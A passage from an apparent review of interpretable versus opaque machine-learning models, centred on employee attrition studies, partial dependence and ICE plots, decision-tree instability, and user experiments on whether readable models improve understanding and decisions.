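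At both sample sizes, the forest and XGBoost classified employees better than the simpler methods they build on. Pay and length of service were the most important variables. Hess used separate monthly datasets, each apparently with one row per employee, so the models could not have used an employee's records from earlier months to classify them, as they may have in the German study. This makes it more likely that the forest's advantage over a single tree is real. However, Hess split each month's employees at random rather than training on one period and testing on a later one. The study did not include a neural network, GAM or EBM.

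The other study reports a result too good to accept without question. In *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants*, Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,767 employees of a large Italian financial company, 309 of whom had resigned. Their random forest had an AUC close to 100, where 100 is perfect. The other models, including logistic regression and a decision tree, scored between 81.6 and 87.2.

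One possible reason is that the two groups come from different periods. The records of people who stayed date from January 2012 to June 2019, and those of people who resigned date from the beginning of 2019. Pay usually rises over the years, and the two most important variables in the forest were salary and a performance premium, so the forest may have learned to tell recent records from old ones. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues acknowledge that the different dates prevented them from studying changes over time, but do not discuss whether the dates could have inflated the forest's score. They removed five other variables, such as education and number of children, because most values were missing for people who had resigned. The company deletes some of this information when an employee leaves, so a blank entry would have indicated that the person had resigned.

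Other work on real employees has produced much lower scores. Pavithran and Vadivel summarise a study of top performers at a financial services firm, in which a random forest was right in 61% to 67% of cases over three months. A near-perfect score on personnel records is therefore a reason to check the test for errors before concluding that the company needs a black-box model.

### Predicting how well people will perform

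Employers also use models to choose among applicants, usually by predicting job performance from tests and questionnaires. The evidence supports a larger role for readable models here. Hess summarises a 2018 study in which Putka and colleagues compared ordinary linear regression with newer methods. The newer methods' advantage was greatest in samples of 50 to 100 people and narrowed as the samples grew to 1,500. A random forest did better than a single CART tree.

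The elastic net was one of the methods that did well. It is a linear model with one weight per questionnaire item, and it shrinks the weights towards zero so that they do not fit chance patterns in a small sample. It performed better than two other linear methods that keep only some of the items. When two items measure nearly the same thing, the elastic net tends to keep both, whereas the lasso, a closely related method, may keep one and lose what the other adds. Landers and colleagues, also summarised by Hess, found in 2023 that newer methods likewise had an advantage over ordinary regression when there were few people for each variable.

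An employer with a long questionnaire and a few hundred past recruits can therefore improve its predictions while keeping a formula that people can read, although a model with a hundred weights is not simple. At the German agency, however, the elastic net had the same kappa as ordinary logistic regression. With over half a million training rows and only 27 variables, there was little need to shrink the weights.

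## Models as instruments for understanding behaviour at work

Employers and researchers also fit models to personnel records to learn about staff, whether or not anyone will use the predictions. They often call this "explaining turnover", a phrase that covers three different questions.

| Question | Example of an answer | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this output? | It predicted a high risk because this person's training score was low and it was their sixth month | Reading the model, or a post-hoc explanation |
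| What regularity do the data contain? | Recruits with low training scores often left after about six months | Checking the pattern on people whose data did not train the model |
| What causes people to leave? | Better training would have kept some of them | An experiment, or a comparison that rules out other causes |

A reader can immediately see how a small tree produced an output by following the path to the leaf. Whether the leaf reflects a lasting regularity depends on how well it describes other employees. Even if the regularity holds in every company, an employer may not be able to use it to predict what would happen if something changed. These gaps are easy to overlook in a readable model, because "low score, sixth month, high risk" already sounds like a reason for leaving.

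### Explaining and predicting

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) uses "explaining" to mean testing a causal theory and "predicting" to mean estimating the outcome for new cases. Description has neither aim and only summarises the data compactly. A researcher who wants to explain turnover might start with the theory that dissatisfaction makes people leave, choose survey questions that measure dissatisfaction, and fit a regression whose form follows from the theory. To predict turnover, the researcher can instead use any column that improves the predictions and let the algorithm choose the model's form.

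Predicting behaviour and understanding it call for different variables. Sick days may predict resignations well because people who have already decided to leave take more of them. In that case, reducing sick leave would not stop anyone from resigning.

The two aims also call for different models, even with the same variables. For a new case, the expected squared error of a prediction is

noise + bias² + variance

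where bias, like approximation error, comes from the model's form, and variance, like estimation error, comes from the limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, because a biased model misdescribes the relationship. A forecaster wants the smallest total, and with few records a simplified model can have it even though its form is wrong. High accuracy is therefore no proof that a model has the right form, and still less that its variables are causes.

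Shmueli wants social scientists to make more predictions, arguing that predictive models can reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for and serve as a benchmark for theories. If a regression based on theory predicts almost as well as the best algorithm, there may be little left to learn about the phenomenon. Yet a search of 1,072 papers published in two leading information systems journals between 1990 and 2006 found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested predictive models properly. *Shedding Light on the Black Box* (2025) reports that models built to explain typically predict poorly when organisational data are large and varied.

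### A tree, a forest and a network at an Indian technology firm

Choudhury, Allen and Endres (2021), in *Machine learning for pattern discovery in management research*, used predictive models to look for patterns in employee turnover. They studied 1,191 entry-level employees whom a large Indian technology firm sent to its nine production centres in 2007. The data have 36,978 rows, one for each month that each person worked there, up to 40 months per person. Each row records whether the person left that month, which happened in 1.3% of rows. The other columns include the person's score in a three-month training course for new recruits, months since starting, university test scores, and the distance from the production centre to the person's home town.

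The researchers set aside the records of 358 employees for the final test and used those of the other 833 to build the models. Because no employee was in both groups, a model could not score well by recognising individuals, as models may have done with the German agency's data. The researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, and compared them with a logistic regression that had a separate constant for each month and a single weight for each of the other variables.

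The best tree used only two variables. It first separated out the 338 employee-months with a training score of 3.995 or lower, well below the average of about 4.5. It then split these by months employed, isolating the fifth and sixth months in a leaf of 38 employee-months. The person left in 10 of them, a monthly risk of 26%, about twenty times the average.

The logistic regression, by contrast, had a negative weight for the training score, which implies that a higher score goes with a lower risk of leaving for every employee in every month. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this weight to the 40 employees out of 833 who scored below 4, and their high risk around the sixth month. They report that for most employees, a higher score appeared to go with a higher risk. The low scorers had only about 8 months of data each, compared with about 32 for everyone else, which suggests that most of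 them left early, though only 10 left in the fifth and sixth months.

A manager using the regression might conclude that raising any recruit's score could help a little, while one using the tree might look instead at what happens to a few dozen people in their first half-year.

### A clear pattern that hardly improves accuracy

The forest had an AUC of 0.746 on this task. Choudhury and colleagues thought no model could do much better, because even the employees at greatest risk usually stayed another month. The tree and the forest had only slightly less error than logistic regression.

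The size of the leaf helps explain why. The researchers measured error by log-loss, which averages −log(q) over all rows, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a model gave the 38 employee-months in the leaf the average risk of 1.3%, its losses on them would add up to about 43.8. Raising the predicted risk to 26% would cut this to 21.9. But averaged over all 25,925 training rows, the improvement is only about 0.0008, compared with the forest's log-loss of 0.0633 on the held-out employees.

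An analyst who compared only the scores could reasonably have kept the regression and missed the pattern. The regression came close to the best score but still gave a misleading account of the training course, which makes this case an exception to Shmueli's use of predictive models as a benchmark.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Choudhury and colleagues could read the decision tree itself, but nobody can read a random forest or a neural network that way, so they used plots to see what those models had learned. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows a separate curve for each case.

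To draw both plots for the training score, a program takes one employee-month, replaces the score with 3.5, leaves every other variable unchanged, and records the model's prediction. It repeats this with a score of 4.5, then 5.0, and so on. The predictions for that employee-month form one ICE curve. The program does the same for the other rows, and the average of all the curves is the partial dependence curve. As a formula, its height at score s is

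(1/N) × [f(s, c₁) + f(s, c₂) + … + f(s, c_N)]

where f is the model, N is the number of rows, and c₁ stands for everything except the training score in the first row. An invented example has four rows:

| Employee-month | Predicted risk if score were 3.5 | If 4.5 | If 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil, month 6 | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Bina, month 12 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chetan, month 20 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Divya, month 30 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
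| Average (partial dependence) | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The individual rows show that a low score adds 24 points to Anil's risk and nothing to anyone else's, although the average suggests that it adds 6 points to everyone's. To make such differences easier to see, Goldstein and colleagues also propose subtracting from each curve its value at a chosen point, so that all the curves meet at zero there. If they meet at a score of 5.0, Anil's curve rises to 24 points on the left and the other three stay flat at zero.

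Averaging can hide a strong relationship. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one variable in about half of the cases and fell equally steeply in the rest, depending on whether a second variable was positive. When they trained a gradient boosting model on these data, its partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the first variable did not matter, while the ICE plot showed some lines rising and others falling.

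An analyst can then colour the curves by a second variable to see what separates the groups. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. The model predicted higher prices for older housing in areas where homes had many rooms, and lower prices where they had few.

### What the plots added to the tree

In the Indian data, the forest's partial dependence curve for the training score was flat except for a sharp jump below 4. This supports the tree's first split but gives little support to the claim that higher scores went with higher risk for most employees. In the ICE plot for months employed, a few curves rose steeply around six months, a sign that length of employment mattered far more for some people than for others.

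To find out who these people were, Choudhury and colleagues varied the training score and months employed together. They calculated each model's average prediction for all 1,600 combinations of 40 training scores and 40 lengths of employment. The tree's plot reproduced the boundaries already visible in its questions. The plots for the forest and the network were more informative, because they showed that both models had also learned a much higher risk for low scorers in their first months. The regression had not, because it applied the same weight to the training score in every month.

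A forest with plots can thus reveal much the same pattern as a tree, but the analyst has to know which pair of variables to plot. Ten variables give 45 possible pairs, each with its own plot. In this case the tree showed the right pair directly. The forest's importance ranking identified the same two variables but could not show that they worked in combination.

The plots are also only as reliable as the model is in the region they cover. Only 338 of the 25,925 training rows are for low scorers, so the part of every ICE curve below a score of 4 depends on what the model learned from those few records, even when the curve is for someone who scored 5.

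### Different samples, different trees

Choudhury and colleagues did not rely on the tree alone, because another sample of the same records could have produced a very different one. An invented table of 100 employees, 20 of whom left, illustrates this. Eight of the 10 employees with low training scores left, as did 7 of the 10 with low verbal scores. The tree starts with training score because splitting by it gives a lower average Gini impurity (0.240) than splitting by verbal score (0.264).

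If the analyst removes two leavers who had low training scores but ordinary verbal scores, the averages become 0.243 and 0.239, and the tree starts with verbal ability. The original tree would lead a manager to examine the training course, and the new one to test applicants' language skills.

According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), which discusses trees in physics, trees that differ in this way perform equally well when the sample is large, so their accuracy does not show that the interpretation has changed. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where analysts who retrain a model as more patient records arrive may find that it has changed notably. The paper proposes a measure of a tree's stability and a method for training more stable trees.

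Rudin considers instability an advantage because, when many trees are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that is easiest to interpret. Rudin adds that linear models have the same problem when their variables are highly correlated, so replacing a tree with a regression may not solve it. Rudin's argument is good for an organisation that needs a scoring rule, but less helpful for someone who wants to know why people leave, because a manager who picks the most sensible of several trees is likely to pick the one that agrees with what they already believed.

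An algorithm's choice between two variables is especially arbitrary when they are highly correlated. It may use either one, and the one it leaves out will seem unimportant. If verbal and training scores at the Indian firm had been highly correlated, some models might have shown a large effect of verbal ability and none of training. Choudhury and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the correlations between variables and checking whether several algorithms find the same pattern.

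The pattern appeared in all three models, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one algorithm. But all three were trained on the same 833 people, so an accident of that sample would appear in all three too. The final test does little to rule this out. The forest's error was about the same on the held-out employees as in the earlier checks, but the pattern affects the error so little that this would probably have been true without the pattern.

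Checking the held-out employees directly would also have been inconclusive. If they resembled the others, they included about 17 low scorers, who accounted for only 4 departures in the fifth and sixth months. The 26% estimate is uncertain, because 10 departures in 38 employee-months are compatible with a true risk of about 15% to 42%. Moreover, the tree selected this leaf because its risk was high, so the same group at another firm would probably have a lower risk.

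### From a pattern to a cause

Even if the pattern held at other firms, it would have several possible explanations. Recruits who did badly in training may have become discouraged. They may have been less suited to the work from the start, in which case a better course would not have kept them. Or managers may have pushed out the weakest recruits after a six-month review, which the data cannot rule out because they record only that a person left. All three explanations would produce the same tree, but each calls for a different response.

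The plots cannot show which of these explanations is correct, although they appear to show what would happen if an employee's score changed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows a variable's direct effect on the model's output, with all other variables kept at their recorded values. Suppose better training led to a more interesting posting, which made people stay. The plot for training would leave out this benefit because it holds the posting fixed. The paper proposes plots that include such indirect effects, but the analyst must first specify how the variables influence one another. These plots still describe the model's predictions, which may differ from what employees would do.

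Choudhury and colleagues note that a partial dependence plot has a causal meaning if the analyst has adjusted for every factor that influences both the variable and the outcome. Few personnel datasets come close to allowing this, because they rarely record motivation, family plans or offers from other employers.

The researchers therefore present their result as something to investigate. They warn against using the data that suggested a hypothesis to confirm it. A proper test needs new data in which something outside the employees' control changes the suspected cause. For example, the firm could give extra coaching to a random half of its low-scoring recruits and compare how many from each half remain after six months.

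### Describing groups of leavers at a telecoms company

A study of a telecommunications multinational presented a decision tree as its main result and did not compare it with a black-box model. It combined a 2016 staff survey in Norway and Denmark with records of who had left voluntarily two years later. The data had 2,932 usable responses and more than 205 variables, of which the researchers kept 113 as possible predictors. Their algorithm, CHAID, chooses splits using a chi-square test, which measures how far the numbers of leavers in each group differ from what chance would produce. Unlike the trees described so far, a CHAID tree can divide a group into more than two branches.

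Of all the employees, 8.6% had left. The decision tree first split them by country, then split those in Norway by how varied they found their jobs and those in Denmark by how free they were to decide how to work. In one Norwegian group, whose members found their jobs very low in variety and believed that social media were important for sharing knowledge at work, 20.7% had left. The researchers called this group "bored workers". A regression with one weight per variable would not have found such combinations unless someone had included them in advance. A list of groups is also easy for a personnel department to discuss.

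The Danish results are a reason for caution. Of employees with very low freedom, 33.3% left, compared with 13.7% of those with low freedom and 34.1% of those with medium freedom. It is hard to see why people with low freedom would be much more likely to stay than those with less or more. With so many predictors and only 834 Danish respondents, chance is a plausible explanation. The tree had an AUC of 0.745, and cross-validation supported its overall performance, but a tree can predict moderately well even if some of its leaves reflect chance.

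The researchers called all three Danish groups "rebels", although the survey answers show only that the employees had limited freedom. They also suggested that increasing job variety could help retain staff in Norway. In the tree, people who reported little variety left more often, but this does not show that more varied work would have kept them. These people may have given low ratings to jobs they already wanted to leave.

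### Building theory from predictive models

Management researchers have tried to turn this kind of exploration into a method. *Algorithm Supported Induction for Building Theory* proposes four stages:

1. Divide the data at random into two samples and put one aside.
2. In the other sample, use a flexible model such as a random forest to find the important variables, then fit a readable model to those variables.
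3. Think of a theory that would account for the pattern, and work out what else should be true if the theory is right.
4. Test both the pattern and the additional predictions on the sample that was put aside.

Researchers can tell the theories apart mainly by testing their additional predictions. If managers at the Indian firm pushed out weak recruits after a six-month review, departures should follow the review dates. If the recruits instead left because they were discouraged, more of them should have been looking for other jobs beforehand.

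The paper demonstrates the method on 1,000 simulated firms with 11 characteristics. Three affect innovation directly, and four affect it through combinations of two. A random forest of 35 trees narrowed the 11 characteristics to five. The researchers then formed 20 terms from these five, including squares and products, and applied the lasso, a linear method that sets unhelpful weights to zero. The lasso kept seven terms, and an ordinary regression on the variables involved showed which effects were real. All the true effects reappeared in the second sample. An ordinary stepwise regression, which adds and removes variables one at a time, also found the true terms but included four false ones.

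According to the paper, accuracy necessarily declines as the demands for interpretability become stricter, but in its own example the readable formula was more accurate than the forest. In the first sample, the formula's mean squared error was 0.43, about as low as the random noise in the data allowed, compared with 0.96 for the forest. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had generated the outcomes with a formula of the same type, which the forest could only approximate.

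The simulation also shows, apparently unintentionally, that the final test provides little evidence about causes. The pattern in the data came only from a correlation of −0.3 that the researchers had programmed in. To explain it, they imagined firms that benefit from weak patent protection and tacitly agree not to sue one another. This theory predicted less litigation where protection was weak, and the second sample confirmed the prediction, so a theory about firms and agreements that did not exist passed both tests. The paper does not ask readers to believe the theory and states that the results are correlational.

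*Data science and automation in the process of theorizing* calls the trade-off between prediction and explanation false, provided that machine learning is one step in a cycle that also includes forming and testing hypotheses. A particular readable model may still be less accurate than a black box, but a researcher can use the black box to find a pattern and a simpler model to state it. An employer that must justify a score to an employee has less freedom, because it has to explain the model that produced the score.

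More recent papers still recommend this use of predictive models. *Talkin' 'Bout a Revolution* (2026) presents building theories from data as a complement to testing them deductively, the usual practice in organisational psychology. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) argues that scholars tend to prefer simple theories that apply to every government department, and that patterns from a model could prompt more complex theories suited to a particular department. A pattern from one workforce may reflect conditions that do not exist in another, which limits how far an employer can apply findings from elsewhere.

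*Algorithm Supported Induction* left human researchers to explain patterns, because the algorithms of the time could not. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, tested whether this is still true. They asked 25 large language models and 73 researchers to predict which features of academic papers would be associated with discussing racial or gender inequality. A random forest had identified the most predictive features, and logistic regression had estimated the direction of each association. The models and researchers also proposed theories to explain the associations, and revised them after seeing the results.

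The language models averaged 0.62 when predicting which single features were associated with discussing gender inequality, and the researchers averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the data. For racial inequality, the two groups were level on single features, but the language models scored much higher on combinations of two (0.40 against 0.13). Pooling the predictions helped the researchers more because their ideas were more varied. Raters who did not know the source judged the language models' theories higher in quality. Those theories contained more causal steps and unobserved variables, but the extra complexity was not associated with more accurate predictions.

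## Experiments on what users understand and decide

A person can, in principle, follow a small decision tree from question to answer. Only experiments can show whether the people who receive a model's predictions understand a tree better than a black box, and whether they make better decisions as a result. A personnel manager who sees why a tree rated an employee as likely to resign may like the explanation, be able to work out how the tree would rate someone else, or choose more wisely whom to offer a pay rise. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a manager may like a clear diagram but misread it, or understand the model perfectly and still make a mistake by following it.

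### How medical students rated five models

Herm and colleagues combined the published trade-off diagrams into one and tested it on two medical datasets. The first was a table of 13 variables for 303 patients, which the models used to predict heart disease. The second contained 3,762 brain scans, 1,683 of which showed a tumour. They trained five models on each dataset and measured their accuracy by 15-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into 15 parts.

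They then recruited medical students online, 100 for the table of heart data and 101 for the scans. The students imagined themselves as physicians, saw explanations of particular predictions from each model, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The students did not know how accurate the models were.

| Model | Heart table: accuracy | Heart table: median rating | Scans: accuracy | Scans: median rating |
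|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

On both datasets, the students rated the tree and the forest as more explainable than linear regression, although the trade-off diagram shows regression as the easiest model to understand and the forest as the second hardest. Herm and colleagues found that perceived explainability fell into three levels rather than along a curve: high for the two tree-based models, middling for regression and the support vector machine, and none for the neural network, which came with no explanation. An organisation therefore cannot expect every small sacrifice in accuracy to make a model slightly more explainable. Switching from the support vector machine to regression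 would greatly reduce accuracy and leave users no better informed.

The ratings for the heart table still look much like a trade-off. Without regression, accuracy rises and the median rating falls at each step from the tree to the forest, then to the support vector machine, and then to the network. The students' ratings conflict more with the diagram's ordering of the models than with the belief that the most accurate model is the hardest to understand.

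Herm and colleagues suggest that the students may have given the forest a high rating, close to the single tree's, because they did not see all of its 100 trees. The students judged only the part shown on their screens, so their ratings are not evidence that people can understand how a whole forest reaches a prediction.

### A ten-point gap that counted as no difference

Herm and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy from deep learning on the heart dataset as almost negligible. In their tests, regression was significantly worse than every other model, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. The tree was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the neural network, which amounts to about 32 more wrong diagnoses among 303 patients, but this difference was not statistically significant.

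The test was weak because each of the 15 parts contained only about 20 patients, so one patient could change a part's accuracy by 5 points. The result is also odd, because the tree's lead over regression, at 10.4 points, was significant despite being slightly smaller than the network's lead over the tree. The experiment therefore does not show that the tree is as accurate as the network.

On the scans, the readable models were hardly usable. Always answering "no tumour" would be right for 55% of the scans. The tree was barely more accurate than that, and regression was less accurate. Each scan has more than 50,000 pixels, and a question about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a physician. This helps explain why the tree's rating fell from 6 to 4. For images, a tree therefore lacks the accuracy and clarity that it can offer for a table of patients or employees.

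### Adding explanations to the neural network

In a second experiment, 98 people rated five kinds of post-hoc explanation for the network that classified the scans.

| What the participant saw | Median rating |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 |
| The areas that matter to the trained network in general | 3 |
| How changes to the scan would change the prediction | 4 |
| The areas of this scan that did not matter | 5 |
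| The areas of this scan that did matter | 6 |
| Similar scans and the predictions for them | 6 |

With the best explanations, participants rated the network as highly as the tree on the heart table, and above the tree's rating of 4 on the scans. The network remained 89.5% accurate. Participants preferred explanations of the case in front of them to explanations of the model as a whole. A works council that wants to check how a company scores everybody needs an explanation of the whole model, which is the kind these participants liked least.

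Herm and colleagues studied which explanations people prefer, regardless of whether the explanations describe the network correctly. Participants could also have given a 6 to a convincing picture of the wrong area. The study did not test whether anyone made better diagnoses. Herm and colleagues assume that perception, understanding and performance are correlated, but experiments using tasks with right and wrong answers give reasons to doubt this.

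### Trees, tables and rules

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to use it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a model: decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several variables in a weighted sum. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

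Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and confidence, and the students also found them the easiest to use. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. The three-leaf tree for predicting resignations, for example, becomes a table with three rows:

| Long commute? | Regular overtime? | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | 80% |
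| No | Yes | 60% |
| No | No | 4% |

An analyst can convert any decision tree into such a table without changing its predictions. The result is therefore a reason to try giving managers the table instead of the diagram, but not an argument against training a tree.

Some trees are also much easier to use than others. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Participants classified cases, explained and checked classifications, and looked for patterns, while the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy. Difficulty depended most on how deep in the tree a person had to go to answer the question. This supports Lipton's suggestion that the work needed for one prediction matters separately from the size of the whole model.

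Counting leaves, the usual measure of a tree's complexity, doesn't capture how many questions it takes to reach a leaf. Two trees can both have four leaves. In one, every employee reaches a leaf after two questions. In the other, 80% reach a leaf after one question, 10% after two and 10% after three, an average of 1.3. The second tree looks lopsided but takes less work for most employees. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring comprehensibility by a weighted sum of the leaves' depths, which can account for such differences.

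### Predicting what a black box will do

These two experiments compared readable models only with one another. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) also tested black boxes, and its participants worked in the relevant fields. One dataset described 1,044 Portuguese students, and the models predicted who would fail the final year, so that a school could offer tutoring. The other described 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, and the models predicted which would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The school and the tax office could each handle only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers measured precision among the 25% that each model ranked highest, as well as ordinary accuracy.

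| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top 25% | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box was only one point more accurate than the best readable model on either dataset, but its precision was 7 points higher for choosing which houses to inspect. A school that insisted on a decision tree would give much of its tutoring to the wrong students. It could instead use logistic regression, which is also readable and matches XGBoost's precision.

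For the user study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing. Each participant saw one readable model, either a tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula, and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations. All the models came with information about which variables mattered most overall. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the variable that mattered most to the model as a whole. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

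On both tasks and in both fields, the difference between the readable models and the forests was not statistically significant. Participants found the readable models more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that readable models were not inherently more explainable. They compare a black box to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture.

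The results for the tree alone are more favourable than this conclusion suggests, because the conclusion pools the tree with the linear regression. In both fields, no other presentation was significantly better than the tree for predicting the model's output. For houses, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the regression or the forest without SHAP.

The tree did worst when participants had to name the most important variable, because many of them picked the one at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch. For houses, 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the regression, 71 chose the grade. A variable that appears lower down in a tree, or several times, may matter more overall than the one at the top, so someone who reads the first question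 as the tree's main reason can be mistaken.

But this task is a poor test of how well people understand a model. Participants saw the profile of one student or house while answering a question about the model as a whole, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this misled some of them. The example screen for the forest without SHAP also shaded each variable by its importance, so a participant could read the answer from the shading without knowing whether more absences raised or lowered a student's risk.

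In the education study, 53% of the people who saw the regression reported being confused, as did 38% of those who saw the forest with SHAP, 27% of those who saw the tree, and 20% of those who saw the forest alone. Confused participants were worse at predicting the model's output, except when they saw the forest alone. Bell and colleagues infer that additional information can overwhelm people, which is plausible. But people who saw the forest alone were shown only a list of variables, so they had little to be confused about, and their low rate of confusion doesn't show that they could challenge the model's output.

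### Whether clearer models lead to better decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions directly. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw a black box. All versions gave the same rounded prediction for each typical apartment, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments had to come from the presentation.

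The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-variable model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, as the researchers expected. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-variable black box. Every version of the model improved people's estimates for typical apartments, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

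The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected the prediction less than participants who saw a black box, even though the weights could have helped them notice the error. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern.

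Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People who studied the weights may have been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. Or they may have been influenced by the high figure they had just worked out as their guess of the model's prediction. People with a black box guessed lower, wrongly assuming that the model would allow for the missing bedrooms.

The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved:

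weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight they give the prediction is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-variable model and the eight-variable black box. People who saw the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes.

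In the fourth experiment, 800 participants gave a price without first guessing the model's prediction, so making that guess could not influence their price. Those who saw the weights again corrected the model less on two unusual apartments. Some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. This favours the first explanation, that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

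An employer that keeps a readable model could still apply this finding. It could ask managers for their own judgement before showing them the prediction, and have the software flag unusual cases, such as an employee whose combination of working hours and salary is rare in the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend both measures but did not test whether they work in other settings. They also suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them.

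The same study shows that a readable model can help the analyst. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could see the large weight on bathrooms. They note that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. A personnel department might therefore gain more from checking a readable model for faults before use than from showing its workings to every manager afterwards.

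### Where the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers showed people. Herm and colleagues' students gave poor ratings to a neural network that came with no explanation, whereas every forest in Bell and colleagues' study came with information about the importance of its variables. On a familiar subject, a ranking of variables may be enough for someone to guess a black box's output. A teacher, for example, already expects a student with low marks to be at risk, and could often predict a sensible model's answer without understanding the model.

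Results differ most for linear regression. It was the easiest model to predict in the apartment experiments, earned middling ratings from the medical students, and confused over half of the education workers who saw it. The number of variables explains part of this difference. In the first two apartment experiments, the clear model with two variables was easy to use, but participants given the clear model with eight did worst at predicting the model's output and estimating prices. Practice probably matters too, since participants in those two experiments practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Herm and colleagues note that their ratings reflect a first encounter, and that teaching or experience might improve people's understanding of a model.

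The tree came first in one study and last on one task in another because users had to answer different questions. A tree helps users see what happens to a particular person, since the answer lies at the end of one path, but it does not directly show which variable matters most overall. Garouani and colleagues describe the lack of standard quantitative measures for comparing explanation methods as an unsolved problem. As long as researchers choose their own tasks, different methods will probably come first in different studies.

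The experiments that measured decisions used linear regression, so they do not settle whether a tree improves decisions. A tree shows the reader fewer numbers, which might reduce the distraction. It also predicts unusual cases differently. The apartment-price regression adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom, while a tree predicts the average price of the apartments in one of its leaves. The tree's mistakes on unusual apartments may therefore be smaller but also harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results could differ for trees, for experts and for decisions such as hiring.

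Workplace evidence gives little reason to assume that users who like an explanation will make better decisions. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations made people more confident but barely affected the quality of their final decisions. In another study they cite, users in an employment setting preferred explanations that made no sense to them over no explanation.

An employer can test whether seeing the decision tree affects its own managers' decisions. It could give all the managers the same predictions for past cases in which it knows who resigned, show the tree to a randomly chosen half, and ask them all whom they would have tried to retain. Some of the cases should be ones the tree got wrong, because if every prediction were correct, managers could do well just by agreeing with the model.

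## Case reports: a hospital study, a lender's contest and a business register

In three documented cases, people had to choose between readable and opaque models for a real task. In the 1990s, medical researchers gave up some accuracy in predicting pneumonia deaths so that they could correct their model. In 2018, a team from Duke University entered a readable model in a credit-risk contest and lost no accuracy. The Danish Business Authority used opaque models for most of its tasks and restricted what those models could do.

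### Pneumonia and asthma

The pneumonia project involved several institutions and compared methods for predicting which patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and reanalysed one of its datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project's most accurate models in the 1990s were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

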